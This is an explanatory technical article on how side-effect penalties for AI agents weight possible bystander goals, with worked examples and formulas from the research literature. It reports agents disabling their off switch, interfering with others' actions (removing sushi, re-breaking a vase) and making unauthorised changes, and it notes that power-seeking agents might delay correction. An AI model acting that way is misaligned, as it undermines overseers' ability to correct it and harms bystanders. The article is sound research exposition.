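# Choosing a probability distribution over other agents' possible goals in side-effect penalties

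## How side-effect penalties measure harm and where the goal distribution enters

A designer subtracts a side-effect penalty from an AI agent's task reward to discourage changes to the environment that the task does not require. Many of these penalties treat a change as harmful to the extent that it makes possible goals harder to achieve. The designer must therefore choose which goals to consider and how much weight to give each one, and these weighted goals form the goal distribution. The choice is hardest when the goals belong to bystanders, meaning people or other agents who share the environment and whose goals the acting agent does not know.

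The usual illustration of side effects comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. Because the reward does not account for the vase, the robot will probably knock it over if doing so saves any time. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to list every such disruption in advance. A general penalty for disturbing things is appealing because it does not require such a list. The paper also argues that disturbances can be expected to be bad on average, because the existing state of a room may already reflect what people want.

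Side effects are now a practical problem for language-model agents that send email and edit calendars. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks. In 15.2% of runs the agent made a change that the user had not authorised, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had asked only for a reply to a customer. Much of that figure comes from deliberately ambiguous requests, where any change the agent made before asking a question counted as a violation. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the runs that achieved the user's goal also included an unauthorised change.

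The researchers could count violations because they had written down, for every task, exactly which changes the request permitted. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on favours that harmed an absent team, and its experimenters also knew who the team was and what would hurt it. The penalty cut the share of harmful outcomes among risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the share of favours that agents granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. A robot in a shared building often has no list of permitted changes and doesn't know who will come in next, so a penalty for that setting has to rest on assumptions about what people might want.

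### States, rewards and values

Researchers usually model the agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process, in which the agent acts one step at a time. For example, the agent might be a robot in a living room with a vase on the floor and a person who may want the vase. A state is a complete description of the room at one moment, including where the robot is and whether the vase is whole. An action is something the robot can do in one step, such as moving left or staying put, and it leads to the next state, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the robot looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time.

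Reward usually counts for less the later it comes. Each step of delay multiplies it by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. For a given reward function, the value function gives the largest total discounted reward that an agent can expect to obtain from each state.

In this framework, a goal is a reward function over states that represents something a bystander might want. Suppose a person wants the vase on the table with flowers in it. One way to write this is as an indicator goal, which gives a reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 for everything else. If the person needs three steps to get there and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the present state's value for this goal is 0.9³, or 0.729. If the robot breaks the vase, the value falls to 0. If the robot carries the vase into the next room, so that the person now needs five steps, the value falls to 0.590. If γ were 1, delay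 would not lower the value, and only the breakage would register. Goals can also take other forms. For example, a person who enjoys looking at the vase has a goal that gives a small reward in every state where the vase is whole.

### The penalised reward and its baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the agent's total reward at each step as

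$$r - \beta \cdot d(s; s')$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $s$ is the state the agent has brought about, $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far $s$ deviates from $s'$, and β is a coefficient that sets how much deviation matters. Their two motivating cases show what β has to do. An agent crossing a room can walk around a vase at the cost of a little time, whereas an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. A suitable β makes the penalty larger than the small gain from walking through the vase and smaller than the reward for the omelette.

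*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) suggests loosely interpreting the coefficient β as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward might be wrong. In practice, designers often start with a high β, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent behaves as they wish. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) warns that this procedure can take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

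A side-effect penalty compares the actual state with a baseline state, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, and counts only the differences. A penalty on every change would also penalize the agent for events it didn't cause, because its surroundings change whether or not it acts.

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, but Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent penalised for distance from that state will resist every source of change, including other people's actions. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a simulated floor of square cells. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent has to reach a goal square elsewhere. With the starting state as baseline, agents under two of the three deviation measures took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would have been an irreversible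 change.

The penalty can instead compare the current state with the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. This removes the incentive, since the person eats the sushi in that case too, but it creates a different one. In another test, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase now counts as a deviation. Several of the penalised agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

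Turner and colleagues proposed a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized for each effect once, when it causes it, and gains nothing by undoing its work. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where this goes wrong. An agent must open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline with a forecast of delayed effects, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door, so it has no reason to close it. The paper recommends the older baseline, which compares outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start.

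Lindner and colleagues concluded that none of these baselines discourages harmful undoing while still allowing the useful kind. They also noted that inaction can itself be dangerous, since a system driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. Which baseline to use remains an open question, separate from the choice of goals.

### What the deviation measure leaves to the designer

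The goals enter through $d$. Krakovna and colleagues showed in the 2018 paper that several proposed measures share one form, which they call a value-difference measure:

$$d(s; s') = \sum_x w_x \, f\big(V_x(s') - V_x(s)\big)$$

The sum runs over goals $x$, each with weight $w_x$. $V_x(s')$ is the value of the baseline state for goal $x$, and $V_x(s)$ is the value of the state the agent has brought about, so a positive difference $V_x(s') - V_x(s)$ is a loss. The function $f$ turns this difference into a penalty.

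In the living room, suppose the person might want the vase for flowers or might want to unroll a rug where it stands, and the designer gives each goal a weight of one half. The robot carries the vase into the next room. The flower goal loses 0.139 in value, as before. The rug goal becomes easier because the person no longer has to move the vase first. If it took three steps and now takes one, its value rises from 0.729 to 0.9, a gain of 0.171. A penalty that counts only losses is about 0.07, and one that counts all change is about 0.15. Changing the weights has a much larger effect than choosing between these penalties. The loss-only penalty is 0.125 with nine-tenths of the weight on flowers and 0.014 with nine-tenths on the rug.

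The choice of which goals to include in the sum can change an agent's behaviour even before the goals are weighted. Some early methods in effect used a single goal, returning to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues tested such a penalty in a gridworld where the agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box right leaves it movable, while pushing it down traps it in a corner. The agent cannot restore the exact original arrangement after either push, so the single-goal penalty was at its maximum both ways, and the agent took the shorter path that trapped the box. Penalties with many goals, some of which required the box to be somewhere other than the corner, led the agent to take the longer, safer path. Relative reachability, one of those penalties, uses an indicator goal for every state, while attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses a set of auxiliary reward functions that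 the designer can draw at random.

Both methods weight all their goals equally, which is itself a substantive choice. The scale of the rewards matters too, because multiplying a goal's reward by ten changes the sum exactly as much as multiplying its weight by ten. Indicator goals all give a reward of 1, which makes this issue easy to miss but does not resolve it. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, which defined side effects by how much they hinder possible future tasks and gave every goal state the same probability, listed the choice of task distribution among the questions for later work.

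The value function $V_x$ also depends on whose abilities are assumed. Relative reachability and AUP use the acting agent's own, so the penalty measures whether the robot could still achieve each goal. If a tall robot puts a shared tool on a high shelf, the penalty is close to zero, even though a shorter person may no longer be able to reach the tool. Amodei and colleagues described avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding harm to others, adding that "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) builds on this idea by giving the agent a probability distribution over value functions that may belong to other agents with different abilities.

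In one experiment by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, two agents each need to enter a factory to make a box, but they have only one key between them. An agent that cared only about its own reward left with the key and scored −24, while the other agent scored −123. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by one point and raised the other's by 90, to −33, so any weight above one ninetieth on the other agent's reward was enough to make the first agent return it. When an agent knows what another needs, as it did here, it can help the other while giving up very little of its own reward. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed how to acquire a realistic distribution over other agents' goals.

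The remaining choice is $f$, which determines whether a penalty counts gains as well as losses. Relative reachability as first proposed counts only losses, while AUP counts changes in either direction. Turner and colleagues defended counting gains with an example about shutdown. Suppose people would switch the agent off if it did nothing. An agent that disables its off switch can then pursue almost any goal better than it could when off, so a loss-only penalty does not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues tested penalties that compare with inaction from the start, and found that agents with loss-only versions disabled the switch while agents with versions that counted all change did not. However, penalizing all change also gives an agent a reason to avoid improvements. Lindner and colleagues gave the example of a chemical plant whose controller finds a free way to capture carbon dioxide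 and should use it.

The same plant shows why adjusting β cannot correct a penalty that measures the wrong thing. Suppose the penalty depends only on the total mass of waste, so it treats oxygen and poison alike. The controller then prefers a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases more of something harmless. Raising β eventually shuts the plant down, and lowering it leaves the preference for the toxic reaction in place. Lindner and colleagues observed that a designer can use value differences to express which effects are bad, but that how to specify those values is still an open problem.

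### The shared workshop

A small example makes it possible to compare goal distributions while holding everything else fixed. A robot has to cross a shared workshop by one of two routes. On route A it knocks the workshop's only key down a drain, where nobody can recover it. On route B it spills glue over ten loose tiles, fixing them permanently in place. Each tile has two different sides, and anyone can turn any tile over until the glue sets.

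A state is defined by whether the key is available or lost and which pattern the tiles show. Ten two-sided tiles can show 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, so there are 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 states. At the start the key is available and the tiles are loose. All 2,048 states can be reached from there, because anyone can turn the tiles to any pattern and drop the key down the drain. The count leaves out the robot's position and any glue. A full model would have to include the glue, since it determines which moves remain possible, but here no bystander would want glue for its own sake.

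One bystander will come in later and need the key. Nobody cares about the tiles. The robot knows neither of these facts.

Several simplifications keep the other choices from affecting the result:

- The routes take equally long and earn the same task reward, so for any positive β the robot simply takes the route with the smaller penalty.
- Nothing in the workshop changes unless the robot changes it, and the crossing is a single action, so all three baselines give the same state, with the key available and the tiles loose.
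- The robot and the bystander can do the same things, so it does not matter whose abilities define the values.
- Both routes only remove possibilities. If γ is 1, no goal becomes easier on either route, and a penalty that counts losses agrees with one that counts all change.

The goals and their weights still have to be chosen. Given what the bystander needs, a working penalty should be higher for route A than for route B.

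## What the weights stand for: belief, frequency or importance

The designer of the workshop robot has to weight the goal of using the key against the goals that involve the tiles. Suppose the key goal gets a weight of 0.1. This could be a belief that there is one chance in ten that the next bystander will want the key. It could be a frequency, if about one visit in ten is for the key. It could also express importance, if the designer has decided that the person who needs the key should count for a tenth of the total. The penalty formula uses the number the same way in all three cases, so the robot takes the same route. Which meaning the designer intends matters when they have to justify or revise the weight.

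### How the three readings differ

Which evidence matters depends on what the weights represent. If they are beliefs, the designer should revise them when the robot notices a locked cabinet or asks the next visitor what they came for. If they are frequencies, they come from something like a log of visits, and one visitor's answer barely changes them. If they represent importance, the designer cannot determine them from a log or a visitor's answer, because they are a decision about how much each person should count.

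An average loss also means something different under each reading. If every goal has a value of 1 while someone can still achieve it and 0 afterwards, route A, which loses the key, has an average loss of 0.1. If the weight is a belief about a single bystander, there is a one in ten chance that route A stops them from doing what they came for. If it is a frequency, about ten of the next hundred visits will fail because the key stays lost. If it is an importance weight, the person may need the key every day and fail every time, and the 0.1 reflects only how little weight the designer gives them.

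Where all three apply, they multiply. Suppose person $i$ has importance $\alpha_i$, visits $n_i$ times, and on each visit has probability $p_i(x)$ of wanting goal $x$. If the damage is permanent, as it is in the workshop, the total weight on goal $x$ is

$$w_x = \sum_i \alpha_i \, n_i \, p_i(x)$$

Someone who visits once a month and always wants the key adds as much to this sum as an equally important person who visits thirty times a month and wants it on one visit in thirty. A designer who records only $w_x$ can't tell which factor a new observation should change.

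### Caring coefficients

The agent that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues designed receives its ordinary task reward $r_1$ and, when it finishes in a final state $s'$, a bonus for the prospects it leaves to others:

$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma \, \alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\, V(s')$$

Here $P(V)$ is a probability distribution over value functions that other agents might have. The group also tried replacing the average with the lowest value in the set. The coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, which the group calls caring coefficients, weight the agent's own reward and the others' prospects, respectively.

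The formula does not specify what $P(V)$ ranges over. The value functions may belong to different agents, be guesses about one agent, or be a mix of the two. In one example, six agents all wanted to play with the same doll. Each agent's value function had equal weight, and the acting agent left the doll close to the majority. The weights in this example describe a population, and each agent's goal is known.

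One of the group's experiments shows how much the interpretation of the weights can matter. An agent fetches a package from a locked mail room and must then leave the only key in one of three storage places. Five other agents may need the key later. Two can enter Room 1, four can enter Room 2, and all five can enter the common area. The acting agent loses one point per step, and the common area is the farthest away. It left the key in Room 1 when $\alpha_2$ was 1, in Room 2 when it was 5, and in the common area when it was 25. The group described the equal weights as uncertainty about which of the five would come next. Under that interpretation, there is a one in five chance that the next agent cannot use a key left in Room 2. If instead all five come in turn and nobody moves the key, one agent certainly cannot use it. The formula gives the same bonus in both cases.

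To separate people from guesses about people, the group gave each agent $i$ its own coefficient $\alpha_i$ and its own set of possible value functions:

$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\, V^{(i)}_j(s')$$

The inner sum represents beliefs about what agent $i$ wants, and $\alpha_i$ represents how much agent $i$ matters. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) repeats the group's earlier example of three agents heading for the same exit. Each agent loses a point per step, and Alice loses 20 points if anyone walks through her garden, which lies on the shortest path. The acting agent gives itself and the third agent, Bob, a coefficient of 1.

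- With a coefficient of 0 for Alice, the agent walks through the garden.
- With a coefficient of 1, it takes the longer path around.
- With a coefficient of 10, it pays 50 points to build a fence, which also forces Bob to take the longer path.

If Bob would otherwise cross the garden once, the fence saves Alice 20 points. At a coefficient of 1, that is less than the 50 points lost by building it. At a coefficient of 10, the saving counts as 200 points, which outweighs the loss from the fence and Bob's extra steps. The agent begins to favour the fence at a coefficient a little above 2.5.

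The agent was certain about Alice's feelings, so her coefficient expressed importance alone. Uncertainty would have affected its behaviour in the same way as a lower coefficient. An agent that gives Alice a coefficient of 10 but thinks there is a one in ten chance that she minds about the flowers acts exactly like an agent that gives her a coefficient of 1 and is sure that she minds. The two would act differently only after learning more about whether she minds, for instance if Alice put up a sign.

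Larger coefficients also do not always produce better results overall. In the experiment with two agents who share one factory key, a coefficient above 1 made the acting agent let the other use the key first, while a smaller one only made it return the key afterwards. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues reported that the larger coefficient lowered the acting agent's score from −25 to −33 and raised the other's from −33 to −25, leaving the total at −58. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much each agent matters, and knowing more about their goals would not settle it.

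The 2024 paper lists other ways to set the coefficients. A designer could give larger coefficients to whoever has the lowest expected return, following a family of welfare functions named after the Gini index of inequality, or let a subgroup's members vote on a common value function. Either way, the designer is choosing a rule for how to treat people, and that rule has to come from outside the environment model.

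### When the agent learns the goal later

The belief reading has the most developed theory behind it. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) described a game between a human and an agent. The human's true reward function $R$ comes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the agent knows $\mathcal{D}$ but not $R$. At a random time $t$, the human tells the agent all of $R$, and the agent then follows the best policy for it. The question is how the agent should behave before $t$, when it can't learn more about $R$.

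Their Theorem 2.7 splits the agent's expected total reward into two parts. Multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1, it equals

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar R(s_i)\big]\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{t,\,s_t}\Big[\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s_t,\gamma)\Big]$$

where $\bar R$ is the average of the reward functions in $\mathcal{D}$ and $s_i$ is the state at step $i$. The left-hand term is the average reward that the agent collects until the human speaks. The right-hand term is its ability, in the state it has reached by then, to optimise whatever goal the human reveals.

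The calculation splits at time $t$ because the agent can respond to the goal only after hearing it. Until then, it must behave the same way whatever $R$ is. For fixed behaviour, expected reward is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state, so averaging the reward functions first doesn't change the result. After time $t$, the agent can behave differently for each $R$, so the calculation has to find the best result for each goal separately and then average those results.

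POWER, which measures the second term, comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). It is an average optimal value with two adjustments:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the value of state $s$ for goal $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction keeps POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose $\mathcal{D}$ draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has POWER 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay put or move once and settle elsewhere has POWER 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

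These figures depend on $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains only one goal, which rewards being in the dead end, then the dead end has the highest POWER. An agent's ability to achieve "a range of goals" therefore depends on both its state and the distribution.

Theorem 2.9 covers the case in which the human has the same probability $p$ of revealing the goal at every step. The agent's best behaviour before hearing the goal is then the best behaviour in an ordinary Markov decision process with the reward

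$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar R(s) + p\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\big]$$

and the discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$. This makes the problem much easier, because games with hidden information are very hard to solve in general, while efficient methods exist for Markov decision processes. A designer who knows only that the goal will arrive after about ten steps on average can set $p$ to 0.1. The resulting distribution of arrival times assumes the least beyond that average. As $p$ approaches 0, the agent can do no better than pursue the average reward. As $p$ rises, keeping goals achievable matters more. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli note that the future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues is approximately a special case, in which $\mathcal{D}$ gives equal probability to an indicator goal for every state.

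They also rewrote the solution as a penalised reward. With $s'_i$ as the state at step $i$ if the agent had followed some default policy from the start, such as doing nothing, the agent should maximise

$$\bar R(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s'_i) - V^*_R(s_i)\big]$$

This objective is the task reward minus β times a value-difference measure. The weights are probabilities, and β is the odds that the goal will arrive at any given step, $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that it will. If $p$ is 0.1, β is 1/9, and if $p$ is one half, β is 1. This gives a clear meaning to the weights and β, which designers otherwise adjust by trial and error.

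However, the match with existing penalties is loose. The baseline values here don't depend on the agent's actions, so they don't affect its choice. Gains for one goal also offset losses for another, whereas relative reachability ignores gains and AUP penalises them. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli wrote that choosing a baseline and a way of counting gains "remains more of an art than a science", and that they had not derived any existing method as a solution to their game.

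The theorems also assume that the time at which the human speaks is independent of what the agent does, so the agent cannot delay being corrected. Outside the game, an agent that maximises its own POWER might delay correction or wander too far for anyone to reach it, as Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warned. In the workshop, it would make more sense to use the bystander's value functions than the robot's. The two-part split still holds, even if the bystander tells the robot nothing, because it requires only that whoever acts later knows the goal and that the robot acting now does not.

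Formally, $\mathcal{D}$ is a belief about one true reward function, but the paper's everyday illustrations are closer to frequencies. An Uber driver without a passenger waits near many probable customers, and an empty restaurant prepares for the orders it is likely to get. For a single customer, belief and frequency agree, since the share of past customers who ordered soup is a reasonable probability that the next one will. A designer without such a record has to find $\mathcal{D}$ elsewhere, and the paper acknowledges that $\mathcal{D}$ is hard to specify. It suggests that existing side-effect methods may work reasonably well across many choices of $\mathcal{D}$, but leaves the question to further theory.

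### Why one average goal cannot replace the distribution

Merging all the possible goals into the single reward function $\bar R$ and protecting its value would be simpler, but this can miss the damage completely. Suppose the bystander wants the tiles to show a certain pattern at closing time, and is equally likely to want X or Y. Getting the right one is worth 1, so the average reward function gives 1/2 for X and 1/2 for Y.

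Now suppose that the glue on route B sets while the tiles show X. Under the average goal $\bar R$, the glued tiles are worth 1/2. Loose tiles are also worth 1/2, because at closing time they can show only one of the two patterns. A penalty based on $\bar R$ is therefore zero, even though the glue halves the value the bystander can expect. If the tiles stay loose, the bystander will arrange whichever pattern they want and get 1 for certain. With the glue, they get 1 only if they happen to want X, which is worth 1/2 on average.

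This happens because optimal value is convex in the reward. For any single policy, the total discounted reward from a state is a linear function of the rewards: it adds up each state's reward times the discounted number of visits to that state. The optimal value is the largest of these linear functions, and the maximum of linear functions is convex. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s)\big] \;\ge\; V^*_{\bar R}(s)$$

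The two sides are equal only if a single policy is best for almost every goal in $\mathcal{D}$. The gap between them is what a person gains by knowing their own goal before choosing how to act, and irreversible damage reduces that gain. If each state's reward under $\mathcal{D}$ is drawn independently from the same distribution, $\bar R$ is the same in every state and gives an agent no reason to prefer one state over another. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli proved that in this case the best behaviour depends on POWER alone.

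### Probabilities need a common scale

So far, every goal in the workshop has had a value of either 0 or 1. Other reward functions have no natural unit. Multiplying a reward function $R$ by a positive number $c$ multiplies the total for every policy by $c$, so the best policy remains the best and $V^*_{cR}(s) = c\,V^*_R(s)$. For a penalty that counts losses, or one that counts all change, a goal's contribution then satisfies

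$$w \,\big|V^*_{cR}(s') - V^*_{cR}(s)\big| = (cw)\,\big|V^*_R(s') - V^*_R(s)\big|$$

Suppose the designer believes there is a 10% chance that the bystander wants the key and a 90% chance that they want a tile pattern that the glue would rule out. If each goal is worth 1, the penalty is 0.1 for route A and 0.9 for route B, so the robot takes route A and sacrifices the key. If the key goal is worth 10, the penalty for route A rises to 1 and the robot takes route B. It would make the same choice if both goals were worth 1 and the probabilities were 10/19 for the key and 9/19 for the pattern, so its behaviour can't show which of the two the designer had in mind. Watching the bystander pursue the key wouldn't help either, because they would pursue it in the same way whatever value the designer gave that goal. The robot therefore can't use a probability on a goal until the designer has decided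 how much achieving that goal is worth compared with achieving the others.

Turner and colleagues addressed part of this problem in AUP. They noted that the size of the auxiliary values is arbitrary, so they divided the penalty by a quantity called SCALE, which is the total value of all the auxiliary goals if the agent does nothing for a step:

$$\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

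$Q_i(s,a)$ is the value for goal $i$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Dividing by SCALE gives the penalty coefficient λ a stable meaning. Another suggestion is to divide by the penalty for some mild action instead. In the paper's gridworlds, reaching the target ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty equals SCALE and the agent's reward for finishing is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never reaches the target, whichever random goals it has.

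SCALE divides the whole sum by a single number, so it does not make the goals comparable with each other. With one key goal and one pattern goal, each worth 1, routes A and B both have a penalty of 1/2. If the key goal is worth 10 instead, the penalties become 10/11 and 1/11. Using a mild action as the divisor has the same limitation. SCALE is also sensitive to changes that should make no difference. Adding 0.1 to a goal's reward in every state leaves its best policy unchanged and cancels out of every value difference. But at the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, it adds 25 to that goal's value in an episode that never ends, which increases the divisor and shrinks the penalty.

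The designer could instead divide each goal's loss by that goal's value under inaction. Multiplying one goal's reward by ten would then leave the penalty unchanged. But completely losing a goal forty steps away would count as much as completely losing a goal one step away, even though the distant goal's value is only about 0.015 when γ is 0.9.

A shared unit such as time avoids these difficulties in some settings. In most of the experiments by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, every agent loses one point per step, so a point means the same for everyone. But when an agent cannot finish at all, the designer must decide how many steps a failure is worth. In the two-agent factory experiment, an agent lost 100 points for failing, so the other agent gained 90 points if the acting agent returned the key. The acting agent therefore needed to give the other only a ninetieth of the weight it gave itself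 before it returned the key. If the penalty for failing had been 20 points and nothing else had changed, the gain would have been 10 points and the threshold one tenth.

The group acknowledged that different agents may gain rewards at very different scales, and called this a classic philosophical problem. They suggested that the caring coefficients might correct for it, but added that appropriate values may be hard to determine. Each coefficient would then reflect both an agent's importance and the units of its rewards, and a reader who saw only the coefficient could not separate the two. For example, if someone divided all of Alice's rewards by ten, a coefficient of 10 would make the agent walk around her garden and no longer build the fence.

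In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) define a goal as a set of states that a person might want the world to be in. Its value is the discounted probability that the person reaches one of those states, so it always lies between 0 and 1. They argue that this avoids arbitrary utility scales and "utility monsters", whose unlimited utility would outweigh everyone else's. Their robot forms no beliefs about what anyone actually wants, and a neutrality axiom requires it to treat all of a person's possible goals alike.

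They handle importance separately, in the step that combines people. Each person's power $I_h$ is a logarithm of how many goals they can effectively achieve, and the total is $-\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$, where ξ sets the aversion to inequality. Suppose ξ is 1 and there are two people, one who can achieve a single goal for certain and one who can achieve eight. Doubling the first person's number of goals raises the total by about 0.85, while doubling the second's raises it by about 0.08. The formula gives more weight to people with less power, regardless of who they are or what they want.

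If all goals run from 0 to 1 and the weights are purely probabilities, the penalty treats every goal as equally worth achieving. One bystander may need the workshop key to reach a first-aid kit, while another is curious about what is in the cupboard. If the robot loses the key, each of them loses a goal worth 1. A designer who thinks the first-aid kit matters more has to put that judgement back into the weights.

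## Equal weight on every state

A designer who cannot say whether a first-aid kit matters more than the contents of a cupboard can give every state the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind built two methods on this idea, relative reachability in 2018 and the future-task reward in 2020. Both use one indicator goal for each state of the environment, so the designer doesn't have to write a list of goals.

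### Relative reachability

The method starts from the reachability of one state from another. This is the value of state $x$ for the indicator goal that pays 1 on arrival at state $y$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy π needs to reach $y$ from $x$. As with the flower goal in the living room, the value falls with distance and is 0 if the agent can never reach $y$. If γ is 1, reachability is the highest probability of ever reaching $y$.

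To compute the penalty, the agent takes each state $x$ in turn and compares its reachability from the baseline state $s'$ with its reachability from the actual state $s$. It keeps the falls, ignores the rises, and averages over all $|\mathcal{S}|$ states:

$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

Krakovna and colleagues calculated this penalty for a room with two vases, which the agent can break and nobody can mend. The room has four states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. The agent's task is to do nothing, so the baseline has both vases intact, and all four states are reachable from it. If the agent breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is intact. With γ = 1, the penalty is 2/4, or 1/2. With γ below 1, it is (1 + γ)/4, because the state with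 only the second vase broken was one step away from the baseline, so losing it counts as γ instead of 1.

The same count works for any number of vases. A room with $n$ vases has $2^n$ states, and an agent that breaks $k$ of them can still reach $2^{n-k}$, so the undiscounted penalty is $1-2^{-k}$. The penalty is 0.5 for one broken vase, 0.75 for two, and almost exactly 1 for a hundred. Relative reachability penalises a hundred broken vases more than one, but only about twice as much. With equal weight on every state, each broken vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before, so an agent that has already broken ten adds less than 0.0005 by breaking another.

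### The future-task reward

In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues derived nearly the same quantity by defining side effects as obstacles to future tasks. They assumed that nobody resets the room between tasks and considered only two tasks, the current one and one unknown future task.

At each step, the agent may simulate receiving its future task. It does so for certain if the current task has just ended, and otherwise with probability $1-\gamma$, since the group read γ as the chance that the current task continues. The algorithm draws a task $i$ from a distribution $F$, finds how many steps $N_i(s)$ the best policy would need to reach that task's goal state from the current state $s$, and pays $\gamma^{N_i(s)}$. Averaged over draws, the agent's bonus is

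$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s), \qquad V_i(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

$D(s)$ is 1 if the current task has ended in $s$ and $1-\gamma$ otherwise, and β sets how much the future task matters compared with the current one. $V_i(s)$ is the reachability of the goal state, as before. The group set $F(i)$ to $1/|\mathcal{S}|$, so the weights are the same as in relative reachability, but each state's weight is now the probability that the next task will be to reach it.

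### Reversibility as a single goal

Early reversibility methods, which rewarded an agent for staying able to return to its starting state, amount to a future-task reward whose goal distribution $F$ puts all its weight on that state.

Its weakness comes from having only one term in the sum. The first irreversible act reduces the value of the only goal to 0, and later acts cannot lower it further. The penalty is therefore the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues made the same point with an agent that either breaks an egg or sets the kitchen on fire. For the same reason, the single-goal penalty in the box test could not stop the agent from trapping the box.

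The group added that the future-task reward penalises every side effect that a reversibility reward penalises, because the starting state is one of the goals. This is correct, but in the workshop the starting state would have a weight of only 1/2,048, so most of the protection has to come from other states that become unreachable along with it.

In the workshop, a narrow distribution can also lead to the right choice by luck. With all the weight on the starting state, route A has a penalty of 1 because nobody can recover the key, and route B has a penalty of 0 because the glue sets while the tiles still show their starting pattern. The robot takes route B and the bystander gets the key. With equal weight on all 2,048 states, most of which differ only in the tiles, the robot takes route A. But if the designer counts a floor without glue as part of the starting state, both routes have a penalty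 of 1 under reversibility, and the robot has no reason to prefer either.

### When the agent gains by interfering

A bonus for keeping future tasks possible also rewards the agent for stopping other people from changing things. Krakovna and colleagues proved this with an environment of two states, $x_0$ and $x_1$. We can think of $x_0$ as a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt and $x_1$ as the same dish after a customer has eaten it. Action $a$ moves the environment permanently from $x_0$ to $x_1$, and action $b$ keeps it in $x_0$. The default action is $a$, so the customer eats the sushi.

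There are two possible future tasks, one for each state. From $x_0$, task 0 has a value of 1 and task 1 has a value of γ, because $x_1$ is one step away. From $x_1$, task 0 has a value of 0 and task 1 has a value of 1. Suppose the agent has no current task and collects only the bonus. Both policies earn the same at the start, in $x_0$. After that, their discounted totals are:

- $\gamma\beta F(1)$ for the default policy, which moves to $x_1$
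- $\gamma\beta\,\big(F(0)+\gamma F(1)\big)$ for a policy that stays in $x_0$

Staying is better exactly when

$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1)$$

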